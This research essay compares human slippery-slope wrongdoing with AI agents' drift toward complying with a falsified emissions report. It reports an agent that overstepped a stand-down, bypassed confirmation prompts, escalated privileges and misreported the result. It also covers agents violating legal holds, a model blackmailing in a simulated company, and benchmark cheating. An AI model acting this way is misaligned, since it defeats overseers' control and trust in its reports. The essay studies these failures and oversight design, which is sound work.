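In four laboratory studies, Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, had participants act as watchdogs over someone else's work, for example by approving or rejecting another person's estimates of the money in a jar. The watchdogs criticized cheating less often when it had grown gradually than when it had appeared all at once.

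This comes closest to Vaughan's account, because the watchdogs had no earlier wrongdoing of their own to defend. But they may have let gradual cheating pass because it is harder to see, since an estimate 40 cents above the last one looks like noise. That would differ from Vaughan's case, in which the O-ring engineers plainly noticed the changes and came to accept them.

Another reason for caution is that Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. The gradual-erosion paper is listed in Many Co-Authors, a project in which her collaborators report where the data in their joint papers came from, but being listed does not mean that anything is wrong with the data. FORRT also records a failed 2025 replication of a different experiment that she and Bazerman published with Lisa Shu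 in 2010. The gradual-erosion result may well be right, but a team that had no part in the original needs to confirm it.

### Cheating for small sums

David Welsh, Lisa Ordóñez, Deirdre Snyder and Michael Christian (2015) tested whether people's cheating grows in this way. Participants solved problems for pay and reported their own scores. For some, the reward per problem rose from round to round. For others, the large reward came abruptly in the last round, and about half as many of them cheated for it as in the first group. Victoria's Police Registration and Services Board, in a summary of the four experiments, quotes the researchers' explanation that small indiscretions are easier to justify. People who have excused one can then extend the excuse to the next, a process psychologists call moral disengagement.

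By the last round, participants in the graded group had also cheated for small sums and learned that nobody checked. A person whose attitude toward cheating had not changed might still cheat more once she knew she would get away with it. The same ambiguity arises with almost any wrongdoing that goes unpunished, including HealthSouth's. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could tell everyone at the outset that no one would ever see their answers.

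Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues (2016), in *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty*, looked for a cause in the brain. Their 55 participants saw large, clear pictures of jars of pennies and advised a partner on how much money each jar contained. The partner supposedly relied on this advice but was really working with the researchers. Overstating the amount would earn the participant more at the partner's expense in one block of 60 trials, benefit both in another, and cost the participant money in a third. The researchers measured each lie by comparing the advice with what the same person said about the same jar when honesty paid best.

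On average, participants overstated the amount by £7.11 when lying helped them and hurt the partner, and by £12.84 when it helped both. The lies grew within each of these blocks. They did not grow when lying cost the participant money, but participants hardly lied in that case to begin with. To address this, a second experiment with 25 people included lies that benefited only the partner. Participants told these lies from the start, but only lies that benefited the participants themselves increased over time.

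In the first experiment, Garrett and colleagues scanned the brains of 25 people, concentrating on regions that earlier studies link to emotion, mainly the amygdala. A lie of a given size produced less activity there late in the block than early on. The more this activity fell relative to the lie's size from one trial to the next, the more the following lie grew, though again only when the lies were self-serving. This would fit a person who feels uneasy about lying at first and gradually gets used to it.

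Engelmann and Fehr call the growth in dishonesty small. The study's correlation of 0.83 between trial number and average dishonesty is consistent with that, because averaging over 55 people removes most of the noise, and even a small increase can then produce a high correlation if it is steady. Engelmann and Fehr also want firmer evidence that emotion is involved, such as falling bodily arousal or participants' own reports. Amygdala activity is an indirect measure of unease, and with 25 people the main brain results were only moderately strong (p = 0.027 and p = 0.021).

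The experiment also differs from Milgram's in that nobody asked participants to tell larger lies. They had the same opportunity to lie for 60 trials and increased the size of their lies on their own. The experiment is therefore evidence that repetition can lead to worse conduct, but it provides little evidence about whether the spacing of a superior's requests matters.

Other studies of repeated temptation complicate the pattern. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) discusses the slippery slope alongside the cheat-at-the-end effect, in which people wait until their last chance to cheat. Comparing only the first and last rounds could make one effect look like the other. *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?* examines satisfaction with pay as a condition under which the slippery slope disappears. Employees who are satisfied with their pay lack the excuse of being underpaid.

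### The bribe that came all at once

In *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues (2017) found nearly the opposite of the usual account, in which people slide into wrongdoing by small steps. In their first study, 86 students each played the head of a construction company bidding for a $120,000 contract. Each company had $50,000 to bid in each of five rounds, and tied bidders split the contract. Players could bypass the auction by bribing the official who ran it.

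In the "steep cliff" version, a player could invite the official on a private vacation, which secured an advantage in all later rounds. In the "slippery slope" version, the player could first invite him to a banquet, which bought a smaller advantage, and then raise it to the full amount with the vacation. The Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up* notes that both routes cost the same overall. (It puts the banquet's advantage at a quarter of later rounds, while Scientific American's *Leaping into Corruption*, which two of the researchers helped to write, puts it at half of later ties.)

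Jacobs reports in *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First* that the odds of a player paying for the vacation, a severe bribe, were 4.82 times higher when the offer was abrupt than in the gradual version. Odds exaggerate the difference a little. If 20% of players in the gradual version had paid for the vacation, odds 4.82 times higher would mean about 55% in the abrupt version, which is still a large gap.

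Three more studies gave the same result. One added a version in which the second bribe was milder than the first, another paid players real money according to their winning bids, and the last used real people for every role. Players consistently rated the severe bribe as less moral than the mild one, so they understood what they were doing. Köbis and colleagues suggest that one bad act is easier to live with than two, because each act threatens a person's belief in her own honesty again. The reason is still uncertain, according to Scientific American.

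Part of the reason may be that the vacation seems to have been open only to players who had already paid for the banquet. *Who Doesn't?* describes an earlier version of the game that did have this rule, which kept a considerable share of participants from ever facing the severe choice. In a hypothetical case, 30 of 100 players buy the banquet and 20 of those go on to buy the vacation, while 55 of another 100 buy the vacation when it is offered directly. The abrupt route produces far more severe bribery, even though two thirds of the players who took the first step also took the second. Many of the 70 who turned down the banquet may have done so because it gained them so little.

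The foot-in-the-door experiments measured whether a small step changes a person's answer to a big request, and they made the big request even to people who had refused the small one. Köbis and colleagues measured which path leads more people to the severe act, a result that also depends on how many refuse along the way. That may be the more practical question for anyone trying to prevent corruption. Because the two questions differ, their result and Welsh's can both be right.

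### Which conduct grows by steps

For a single, unmistakable act that a person can commit on her own initiative, the evidence supports one large step better than a gradual slide. Köbis's four studies agree with one another, include real money and real opponents, and have public data. But they come from one team and one game, and the gradual route had only two steps in quick succession. Köbis says people might be especially reluctant to behave corruptly twice when the decisions come close together.

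The evidence that wrongdoing grows gradually is stronger for conduct that people repeat often and can excuse each time, such as rounding up a score or shading an estimate. Dishonesty of this kind does grow, but modestly, and Garrett's participants stopped well short of the largest lies available to them. No laboratory study has followed a group from rounding errors to a fraud like HealthSouth's.

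The evidence for normalization of deviance, in Vaughan's sense, is mostly historical. An experiment would need a group with its own standard, a stream of ambiguous anomalies, new members arriving, and enough time for the standard to shift. The watchdog studies cover only one part of this, and they are the studies most in need of replication. Still, the written shuttle record shows the standard shifting from one review to the next, so the shift is unlikely to be a product of faulty memory or hindsight.

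On this evidence, splitting the falsification of a report into five requests could make the analyst either more or less likely to comply. The manager in the emissions case might get further with a series of small corrections, because each one has an excuse. But if every extra request gives the analyst another chance to object, the manager might do better to ask for the false summary straight away.

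### What agents inherit from one another

The human processes depend on different conditions. A group of agents meets only some of them, while the people who approve the agents' actions meet nearly all of them.

| Ingredient | In human organizations | Among agents | In the people who approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared records | Earlier approvals become the standard | Notes, summaries, scripts and edited files | Approval logs and standing permissions |
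| Turnover | Newcomers learn a practice as the method | Every new session is a newcomer | New staff inherit old settings |
| Incentives | Bonuses, targets, launch dates | No pay, but training that favours finished tasks | Deadlines, and time saved by saying yes |
| Rationalizing talk | Harmless names and shared excuses | The wording of notes | The same wording, plus the agent's explanation |
| Emotional habituation | Repeated lies cause less unease | Nothing carries over unless someone writes it down | As in anyone else |

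Institutionalization has the clearest counterpart among AI agents. If one agent writes a script that deletes emissions readings above the legal limit, the next can run it every month without having to decide whether to delete them. The script needn't contain any sign that the deletion was once controversial. This is a stronger form of routine than an office habit, because a person following a habit may remember that people once argued about it.

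Notes can carry and change a practice in the same way. Suppose that each time an agent hands the emissions job to its successor, its summary has an 80% chance of keeping the word "probably". After five handovers, the word survives in about a third of cases (0.8⁵). Random loss alone wouldn't produce drift towards worse conduct, since summaries could lose permissions as easily as warnings. But the errors may run mostly in one direction, as they did when the agents in Liang and colleagues' study recorded a user's permission.

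Agents also turn over much faster than employees. HealthSouth went through five finance chiefs over several years, whereas a job that runs in a fresh session every night uses a new agent each time. New employees sometimes ask why things are done a certain way, and their doubts are one of the few checks on a bad routine. A new agent could provide the same check if it read the original rule alongside the notes. If it reads only the notes, it can't tell that the practice departs from the rule.

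Incentives and habituation transfer less well to AI agents. Garrett's participants told increasingly large lies only when they themselves benefited, and an agent that falsifies a report for its manager looks more like the participants who lied for their partner at a steady rate. Habituation also requires a feeling that fades. Earlier lies in an agent's transcript might make another lie more likely, but that would be an effect of precedent and would end when someone deleted the transcript.

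Existing experiments with several agents don't test this kind of drift. The two peers in Barkett and colleagues' study agreed about a failing division, but neither inherited a standard from a predecessor. A direct test would pass the emissions job down a chain of ten agents, each reading only the previous agent's notes and files. Each agent in a second chain would also read the regulator's original rule. If only the first chain deleted more and more valid readings, moving baselines would be the likely cause. If both did, showing agents the rule would not be enough to prevent the drift.

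### An unauthorized installation in twelve minutes

A case from a working laboratory shows how a refusal can get lost among several agents. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a six-agent system that handled daily work for an epidemiology group at the University of Cincinnati. The main agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and could execute any command on the machine. An oversight agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and reviewed its work. The corresponding author built and ran the system and took part in the incident, so he was evaluating his own setup, although the account is based mainly on logs.

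The head of the lab had asked both agents about a software tool. The main agent recommended "immediate installation." The oversight agent objected that nobody had examined the security risks or shown that the lab needed the tool, and the head agreed not to install it. The oversight agent then messaged the main agent to stand down, and the main agent acknowledged the message.

Six hours later, the head forwarded a social media thread praising the same tool and asked, "Any insights from today?" The main agent presented the tool as the answer to a configuration problem. The head replied "continué", meaning it should keep talking. The agent wrote that it would proceed with his approval and started installing the tool in the same turn.

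| Step | What the agent tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Install, with the usual confirmation prompt | Aborted at the prompt |
| 2 | Install, with a flag that skips the prompt | 107 components installed, registry of 17 existing skills overwritten |
| 3 | Install across the whole system | Succeeded |
| 4 | Set up access to online accounts | Failed |
| 5 | Install a package as administrator | Blocked |

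After about twelve minutes, the head of the lab asked what it was installing and told it to stop, and it did.

Cuadros and Maiga compare the sequence to escalation of commitment and write that a technical failure triggered each new step. Their own record only partly fits this account, since the second and third steps both succeeded. The harm also did not rise steadily. The agent did the worst damage at step 2, when it overwrote the registry, but it had already committed the decisive breach when it began installing something it had been told to leave alone. This looks more like Köbis's steep cliff, after which the agent tried the usual ways of getting software to run, each of which happened to need more privileges than the one before.

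There was no slow change in the lab's standards either. The logs from the previous two weeks contain no comparable installation, and the head of the lab objected as soon as he noticed. In both this case and the shuttle's, a decision was on record but did not bind anyone. NASA waived its launch constraint flight by flight. The Cincinnati stand-down was an ordinary message among many, competing with an instruction to "be resourceful before asking", and no software enforced it.

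The oversight agent found and removed the system-wide package during a routine review 18 hours later, but people learned of the 107 components and the overwritten registry only from a forensic review days afterwards. The main agent's report would not have helped much. The agent first described the episode as an installation that had failed because something was missing, and it reported broken rules only when questioned systematically. A later agent that inherited the first description as a note would have found an unfinished job.

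Cuadros and Maiga caution that one incident can't establish which factor was responsible. The agent was already inclined to get the tool before it saw the thread, its instructions conflicted, and nothing restricted its access. Any of these might have been enough. They recommend turning a refusal into a rule that software enforces, and asking for fresh authorization whenever an action needs greater privileges. An authorization prompt at step 3 would have given the head of the lab a clear point at which to stop, which the switches never gave Milgram's participants.

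### The people who approve agents' actions

Such prompts work only if the person reading them still pays attention. Someone who supervises an agent may approve dozens of actions a day, each much like the last. That puts them in the same position as Gino and Bazerman's watchdogs, or the reviewers who passed one damaged O-ring after another. This part of the comparison needs no assumptions about how models work, because the supervisor is also human.

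A supervisor who approves too much may have let her standard slip. She may also be tired of prompts and click without reading, or have reasonably learned that the agent is usually right. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing three groups of supervisors the same final request, to delete every reading above the legal limit. One group would first approve a series of increasingly doubtful deletions, another would first approve the same number of harmless ones, and the third would see only the final request. If the harmless series raised approval of the final request as much as the doubtful series did, fatigue or trust would be enough to explain the increase.

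Monitoring by a second model raises a similar design question about how much history the monitor should see. If it sees only the current action, earlier approvals can't sway it, but it can't tell that 12 deletions are the latest of many. A monitor that reads the full history can add them up, but it may treat what it approved before as the standard. The oversight agent in Cincinnati had its own context and never saw the thread that preceded the installation, which may have helped it recognize the package as unauthorized.

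The shuttle engineers needed a comparison with the original design, and the prompt on a supervisor's screen can easily include one like it. If the prompt says only "Delete 12 more readings?", she will tend to compare this request with the last one. To make her compare it with the file that came from the sensor, the prompt could say, "This file has lost 40 of its 365 daily readings, 31 of them above the legal limit. Delete 12 more?"

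## Which mechanisms an agent can share and which need a human mind

People who approve an agent's actions can keep approving them for all the usual human reasons, including pride, fear and fatigue. The agent itself is a harder case, because a model's earlier compliance can make its later compliance more likely without any of these. Earlier agreement in the transcript may make further agreement more probable, the model may have learned from human text how stories of gradual compliance continue, or training may have rewarded it for finishing tasks. Any of these could produce behavior that looks like a human failing.

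### Precedents as evidence of what comes next

A language model produces its next action by continuing the whole transcript, much as it learned to continue documents in pre-training. If a clerk in a story has signed three false invoices, he is more likely to sign another than he was at the start. Similarly, a transcript in which the assistant has complied several times is evidence that this assistant tends to comply.

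An example with invented numbers shows how this could add up. Suppose a model grants a doubtful request 5% of the time when the transcript contains no precedent, and each precedent adds 0.5 to the log-odds of complying. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of complying divided by the chance of refusing. A 5% chance has log-odds of −2.94, so after n precedents the log-odds are −2.94 + 0.5n.

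| Precedents | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of complying | 5% | 8% | 13% | 19% | 28% | 39% | 51% |

Adding 0.5 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by 1.65. That would be the right adjustment if each compliant step were 1.65 times as common among assistants that will grant the final request as among those that will refuse it. In the emissions case, correcting the units should add nothing, since honest and dishonest assistants both do it, but deleting readings because they exceed the limit should add a lot. The final compliance rate also depends on the starting rate. A model that complies 0.1% of the time without precedents would reach only 2% after six, which a small experiment could easily miss.

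*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's earlier errors affect its later answers, using a task that offers no temptation. The researchers gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers. On every turn the model received one word and added its number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then checked the model's answer on turn 100. They counted it as correct if the model had added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

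Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect after a long history of correct answers, but they still got worse when the history contained errors. No one had instructed the models to give wrong sums, and they had no investment in the earlier ones.

Qwen3's reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, did not show the effect. Their accuracy held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, may have made these models aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. They also suggest that the models may have treated each turn as a new problem because the transcript left out their reasoning from earlier turns. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the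 models did not refer to their earlier answers.

An agent doing real work may be less able to ignore its past than a model that can recompute a total from the list of words. An agent halfway through an emissions report, for example, has to read its earlier work to continue.

In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how precedents affect agents that have a rule to enforce. In one version of the task, small models worked through ten requests to delete files and had to spare any file under a legal hold. The seventh file was always under a hold. The third was either an ordinary file or one whose hold the legal department had lifted, so deleting it was correct either way.

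Having the lifted hold in the queue made the later violation more common in all 13 models, though for two of them the increase could have been chance. Nemotron-3.5, the most affected, broke the rule in 84 of 1,536 runs after an ordinary item and in 813 of 1,536 after the look-alike. This one precedent added about 3 to the log-odds, as much as all six in the invented example, and in a separate test three more look-alikes added little. Real precedents therefore needn't add up evenly, and the first may do most of the work. (For each model, the paper reports the sampling setting with the largest effect, so ordinary settings may show less.)

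The model's own action seems to have mattered. When the researchers edited the transcript so that the model had skipped the look-alike, it became more likely to skip the restricted item too. The same edit to an ordinary item had about a fifth as much effect. Violations also rose as the look-alike came closer in value to the restricted item, for example when the two refunds were similar in size. The same effect would apply to a series of small steps, because each request would come just after a close precedent, but the study did not include any queue that got gradually worse.

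Most of the models answered that the restricted item was allowed when asked for a one-word verdict before acting. Writing each item's status beside it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested. The models seem to have misapplied a permission rather than knowingly broken a rule, so they resemble the shuttle's reviewers more than Milgram's trembling participants.

Precedents alone may have little influence on the most cautious models. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) gave 17 models short scenarios that began with three harmful steps, then had them choose among two safe and two harmful actions. Under neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 never chose a harmful action. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose one 76% of the time, or 47% when the options appeared in other orders. The study didn't test a harmless history under neutral instructions,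 so we can't tell how much of the 76% came from the earlier steps. When told to stay consistent with past conduct, most of the models chose harm after the harmful steps, including all four cautious ones, but the same instruction had little effect after a harmless history.

A habit of copying should also appear in harmless tasks. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, by Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), reports that agents heavily weight their own previous responses and imitate them as if they were worked examples, especially when the transcript is longer. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports that models' final answers stuck as closely to their previous ones after a poor conversation as after a good one.

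Removing a bad step may help more than commenting on it. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) describes an earlier study in which feedback about a failed call backfired. Replacing the call with a description of the failure removed most of the problem, but an explicit instruction not to repeat the call did not.

### Patterns learned from people

A model could also slide into step-by-step compliance by imitating the human behaviour it has learned. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, point out that representing the feelings of people in a text helps a model predict what they will do, since a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one. Developers can't specify what the assistant should do in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it knows about people.

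If post-training doesn't cover requests like the fourth one in the emissions case, the model might imitate the familiar story of the bookkeeper who falsifies one figure and then another, and might even repeat the bookkeeper's excuses.

This explanation fits almost any human-looking result, but it can be tested where what people write differs from what they do. For example, stories about fraud usually begin with a small offense, but players in Köbis and colleagues' bribery game paid the severe bribe more often when it came all at once than when it came gradually. A model that worked up to the severe bribe gradually in that game would be following the stories rather than the players' behavior.

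Staw's investment task is a rough test of the same kind. A model imitating his well-known result would give more money to a failing division it had chosen itself than to one someone else had chosen, but the model that Barkett and colleagues tested gave slightly less. This is evidence against imitation in this one case, unless the model was following the textbook advice to avoid escalation.

### Training that rewards finished work

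Post-training may also push an agent to continue. If the people or programs that score its work check whether the report is finished but seldom check how the agent finished it, training will make finished reports more likely and objections rarer. But this alone would raise compliance with the first request as much as with the fifth.

An agent could become less likely to refuse as it nears the end of a task because it has fewer chances left to fail. In another invented example, training awards 1 point for a finished report and 0.5 for a well-explained refusal, and each remaining step has an 80% chance of success. With five steps to go, continuing earns 0.8⁵ = 0.33 points on average, so refusing scores better. With three to go, continuing earns 0.51, and with one to go, 0.8. Training on these scores would favour agents that refuse early and continue late. The work already done affects this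 choice only by reducing the number of steps left, though an observer might call the pattern escalation of commitment.

The evidence for such an effect is indirect. Pihlakas and Dagohoy cite Zhong and colleagues (2025), who observed a strong drive to finish tasks that led agents to cheat on benchmarks they could not solve. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a safety test for agents with stored memories, describes a "task-completion bias" in which agents follow a workflow that succeeded before, even if doing so now means sharing passwords.

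The deadlines that led purchasing assistants to ignore the environmental rule in Okamoto and colleagues' experiment may work in a similar way. When the researchers added an instruction to obey the law whatever the user wanted, compliance fully recovered in only one of the 12 models, Qwen 3.5 Flash. They suspect that training for helpfulness overrides training to follow rules. However, models that their developers describe as trained on agent tasks were among both the most and the least law-abiding. If rewards for finishing tasks were the main cause, those models should have complied less as a group. Developers' descriptions are a crude guide to training, so a proper test would compare two copies of one model, only one of which had been rewarded for finishing tasks.

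Reinforcement learning could make a reasoning model less likely to follow a bad precedent but also less likely to stop before a job is finished, and a single compliance rate would not show these effects separately. Tian and colleagues targeted precedents directly by training affected models on queues that paired a restricted item with a permitted look-alike, and the share of runs without a violation rose to nearly 100%.

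### The human mechanisms one by one

The table below lists the human mechanisms from earlier sections, with an assessment of whether an agent meets the conditions for each. The last column covers only evidence from language models.

| Mechanism | What it needs | Does an agent have this? | Evidence in models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing breakpoint | A series in which no step stands out | Yes, whenever requests arrive in such a series | Weak, because nobody has compared a smooth series with one that jumps |
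| Shifted baseline | A standard that moves with what was last accepted | Yes, through transcripts, notes and files | Moderate for permissions that spread, weak for gradual worsening |
| Consistency | An earlier act that implies how to act next | Yes, as text; a self-image is another matter | Moderate, but the direction depends on the request |
| Self-justification | A choice of one's own and a stake in its having been right | The choice, yes; the stake is doubtful | Weak for later actions, stronger for ratings of past ones |
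| Felt loss | A loss that hurts until something recovers it | It can read about a loss; nothing shows that it hurts | Weak, with little or no sunk-cost effect in the clearest tests |
| Emotional habituation | A feeling that fades as the act is repeated | No known feeling, and no store for it outside the transcript | None |
| Deference to authority | Someone whose wishes carry weight | Yes, from training to follow instructions | Good for a manager's permission, small effects for rank |
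| Identification with a purpose | Caring about the project | A prompt can state the purpose; caring is doubtful | Hardly tested |
| Career stakes | Something to lose after the task | Only if the prompt invents it | Weak |

Models may share something like self-justification, since some evidence suggests that they judge their own work leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write code or take actions on a computer and then rate the result. The code or action appeared either in the model's own previous turn or in a user's message in a fresh conversation. GPT-5 rated a working piece of its own code above a failing one about 99% of the time in a fresh conversation, but 92% of the time when the code was in its previous turn, mainly because it overrated the failing code. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or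 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, and 0 when it had just leaked them itself.

Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect on the bias. The bias was strongest when the model had actually produced the action, and it often vanished when the researchers replaced that action with another model's. This may be why Xiao and Yu, who only labelled notes as the model's own work, found no effect of authorship.

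If models merely continued whatever text was in the assistant's turn, another model's action placed there should have had the same effect. Khullar and colleagues think models somehow recognize their own answers. A model could do that without any stake in being right, and lenient ratings don't show that it would then do something worse. Still, this result is the best reason so far to take self-justification in agents seriously.

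Unexpectedly, gpt-oss-120B resembled people in resisting blunt orders. As a purchasing assistant, it followed the regulation 67% of the time when an employee said "I know what the regulation says, I'm making the call", but 9% of the time when the employee mentioned a deadline. Milgram's participants likewise resisted the fourth prod, which was a bare order. But safety training may simply have taught the model to treat blunt orders as attacks, which would have nothing to do with believing in a project.

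A model can also respond to stakes without having any of its own. Gemini 3 Flash always followed the regulation when its instructions stated it as a firm requirement and mentioned no penalty. When the instructions mentioned a small and unlikely fine, it complied only 34% of the time, but it always complied when the fine was large and likely. The model seems to have weighed the expected fine against the price of a certified supplier. Both were costs to the company, and an agent has no salary or reputation to protect unless a prompt gives it one. In the shock experiment, a threat to shut the model down made hardly any difference.

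### Whether motives are the dividing line

The table suggests that agents can share the mechanisms that need only a record of earlier steps, but not those that need a motive. There is a good case for this distinction, because NASA passed on its standard for O-ring damage through documents, while a manager's dread of admitting a mistake leaves with the manager. The distinction also affects which remedies should work, since making failure less threatening should help only someone who feels threatened.

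A model that lacks a motive can still act it out, and a remedy that works on humans may still work on the model. For example, a model playing a proud executive may defend a failing division as stubbornly as a proud executive would, for as long as the role lasts. Reassurance might even make it less stubborn, because characters in stories often calm down when reassured.

Sofroniew and colleagues strengthen this objection, because they found something inside a model that corresponds to the acted emotion. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average across all emotions, which gave them a pattern of activity, or vector. The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the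 activation of some vectors changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

The researchers could also add a vector to the model's activity while it worked, a technique called steering. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity made it more likely to prefer that activity, and adding "hostile" made it less likely to. In a simulated company, the model used blackmail in 22% of cases. Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that the rate rose to 72% when the researchers strengthened "desperate" and suppressed "calm", and fell to 0% when they did the reverse.

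These results suggest that emotional language in a transcript is more than decoration, because the representations behind it can change what the model does. Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that the model feels anything, and they found no persistent activity that would amount to a lasting mood. But the model can still work out from earlier parts of the conversation what the assistant would be feeling by now.

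Goldenberg and Gross, who study human emotion, argue that the model has learned to represent emotional concepts, which falls short of having emotions. Fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. They see no such changes in the model. Their criticism is fair for what the study measured but goes too far as a claim about the model, because the weight a language model gives to different parts of its input does change with the input. Researchers could measure whether the "afraid" vector narrows that weighting.

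*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a user or a fictional character. Steering doesn't rule this out, because a concept that helps the model predict text will also influence the text it produces. Evidence that an emotion belongs to the system itself would have to track the system's history in a way that human emotion concepts couldn't fully explain.

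Neither convincing acting nor an internal vector shows that an agent feels discomfort or has a self-image to protect, and self-justification in people is thought to depend on one of these. Motives are a reasonable guide to how people and agents might differ, but they are a poor way to predict whether an agent will escalate.

Changing the role in the prompt would help distinguish a motive that belongs to the character an agent is playing from one the model has more generally. If the agent stops defending its earlier deletions when the prompt describes an analyst who doesn't mind being wrong, the motive probably came from the original character. Researchers could also look for a counterpart to the habituation seen in people who lied repeatedly, whose amygdala activity fell. They could measure a model's "guilty" vector over a series of equally serious deletions. If the vector weakened each time,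 and strengthening it brought refusals back, the model would have something that worked like habituation, whether or not it felt guilty.

### Five routes to the false summary

The emissions report can separate several of these causes. In every run, a manager asks the agent to state in the summary that emissions never exceeded the limit. The agent has the same edited file and half-written report each time, and the prompt says that the missing readings include every one above the limit, because an agent that received only the last request might otherwise comply out of ignorance. The runs differ in what comes before that request.

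1. The last request comes alone.
2. The agent first does four unrelated jobs of similar length, such as tidying a staff rota.
3. The agent first reads a log in which another agent handles the four earlier requests.
4. The agent handles the four earlier requests itself.
5. The agent handles them itself, but a different manager of the same rank makes the last request.

The agent's own steps have to be genuine, given what Khullar and colleagues found. When an agent refuses one of the earlier requests, the manager should still make the last one, with a note that a colleague has completed the edits, so that the comparison includes the most reluctant runs. Each log of another agent's steps should be an exact copy of one of the genuine runs, including any refusals.

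This table gives the predicted change in compliance from the level when the last request comes alone.

| Cause | Unrelated work | Another agent's steps | Own steps | Own steps, new manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precedents in the transcript | None | Rise | Rise | Rise |
| Missing breakpoint or shifted baseline | None | Rise | Rise | Rise |
| Private consistency, self-justification, felt loss or habituation | None | None | Rise | Rise |
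| Wish to appear consistent to the manager | None | None | Rise | None |
| Deference, identification with the purpose or career stakes | None | None | None | None |
| Rewards for finishing | None | None | None | None |
| Imitation of human stories | None | Little | Rise | Depends on the story |

Some causes share a row or a prediction, so a few additions are needed to tell them apart. The order of the steps matters for a shifted baseline but not for precedents. Moving the unit correction from the start to just before the last request would leave the precedents the same, but it would make a baseline set by the last accepted step much stricter.

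Deference and rewards for finishing could make compliance high in every condition without creating differences between conditions. An experiment could test deference by having a junior colleague make the last request. It could test the effect of finishing by having the manager ask for the false statement while ten sections of the report are still unwritten. An agent drawn towards completion should then be less willing to comply.

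The five conditions are not well suited to testing felt loss, because people sometimes continue a project to avoid wasting what others have spent on it. If an agent did the same, the half-written report would influence it to a similar degree in all five conditions. A better test would vary how much had already been spent on the report, as in the software library example.

Imitation is the hardest mechanism to isolate because a model that has learned how people behave could reproduce the pattern in any other row. The researchers could repeat the experiment with an invented task that doesn't resemble any familiar story of fraud but has equally clear rules and harms. If having taken the earlier steps itself no longer made the agent more likely to comply, imitation would be the most likely explanation for the original result.

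The unrelated jobs control for the mere presence of earlier turns, which lowered compliance in Jordan's experiment. Comparing agents that took the earlier steps themselves with agents given only the last request shows how much compliance a manager would gain by working up to that request. Comparing them with agents given unrelated work first shows how much of that gain comes from the steps themselves.

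A test could also compare a new manager who replaces the first with one who joins a conversation the first can still read. Jordan cites human studies in which changing the requester reversed the door-in-the-face effect unless the first requester stayed present. If an agent's compliance fell only when the first manager had left, that would look like concern for appearances, though the agent might also comply in the shared conversation because it infers that the first manager still approves of the work.

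About 300 runs per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30%. Jordan found that the effect varied so much between requests that precision depended on how many different requests were used. Sixty invented cases with five runs each would therefore be more informative than 300 runs of a single factory's emissions report.
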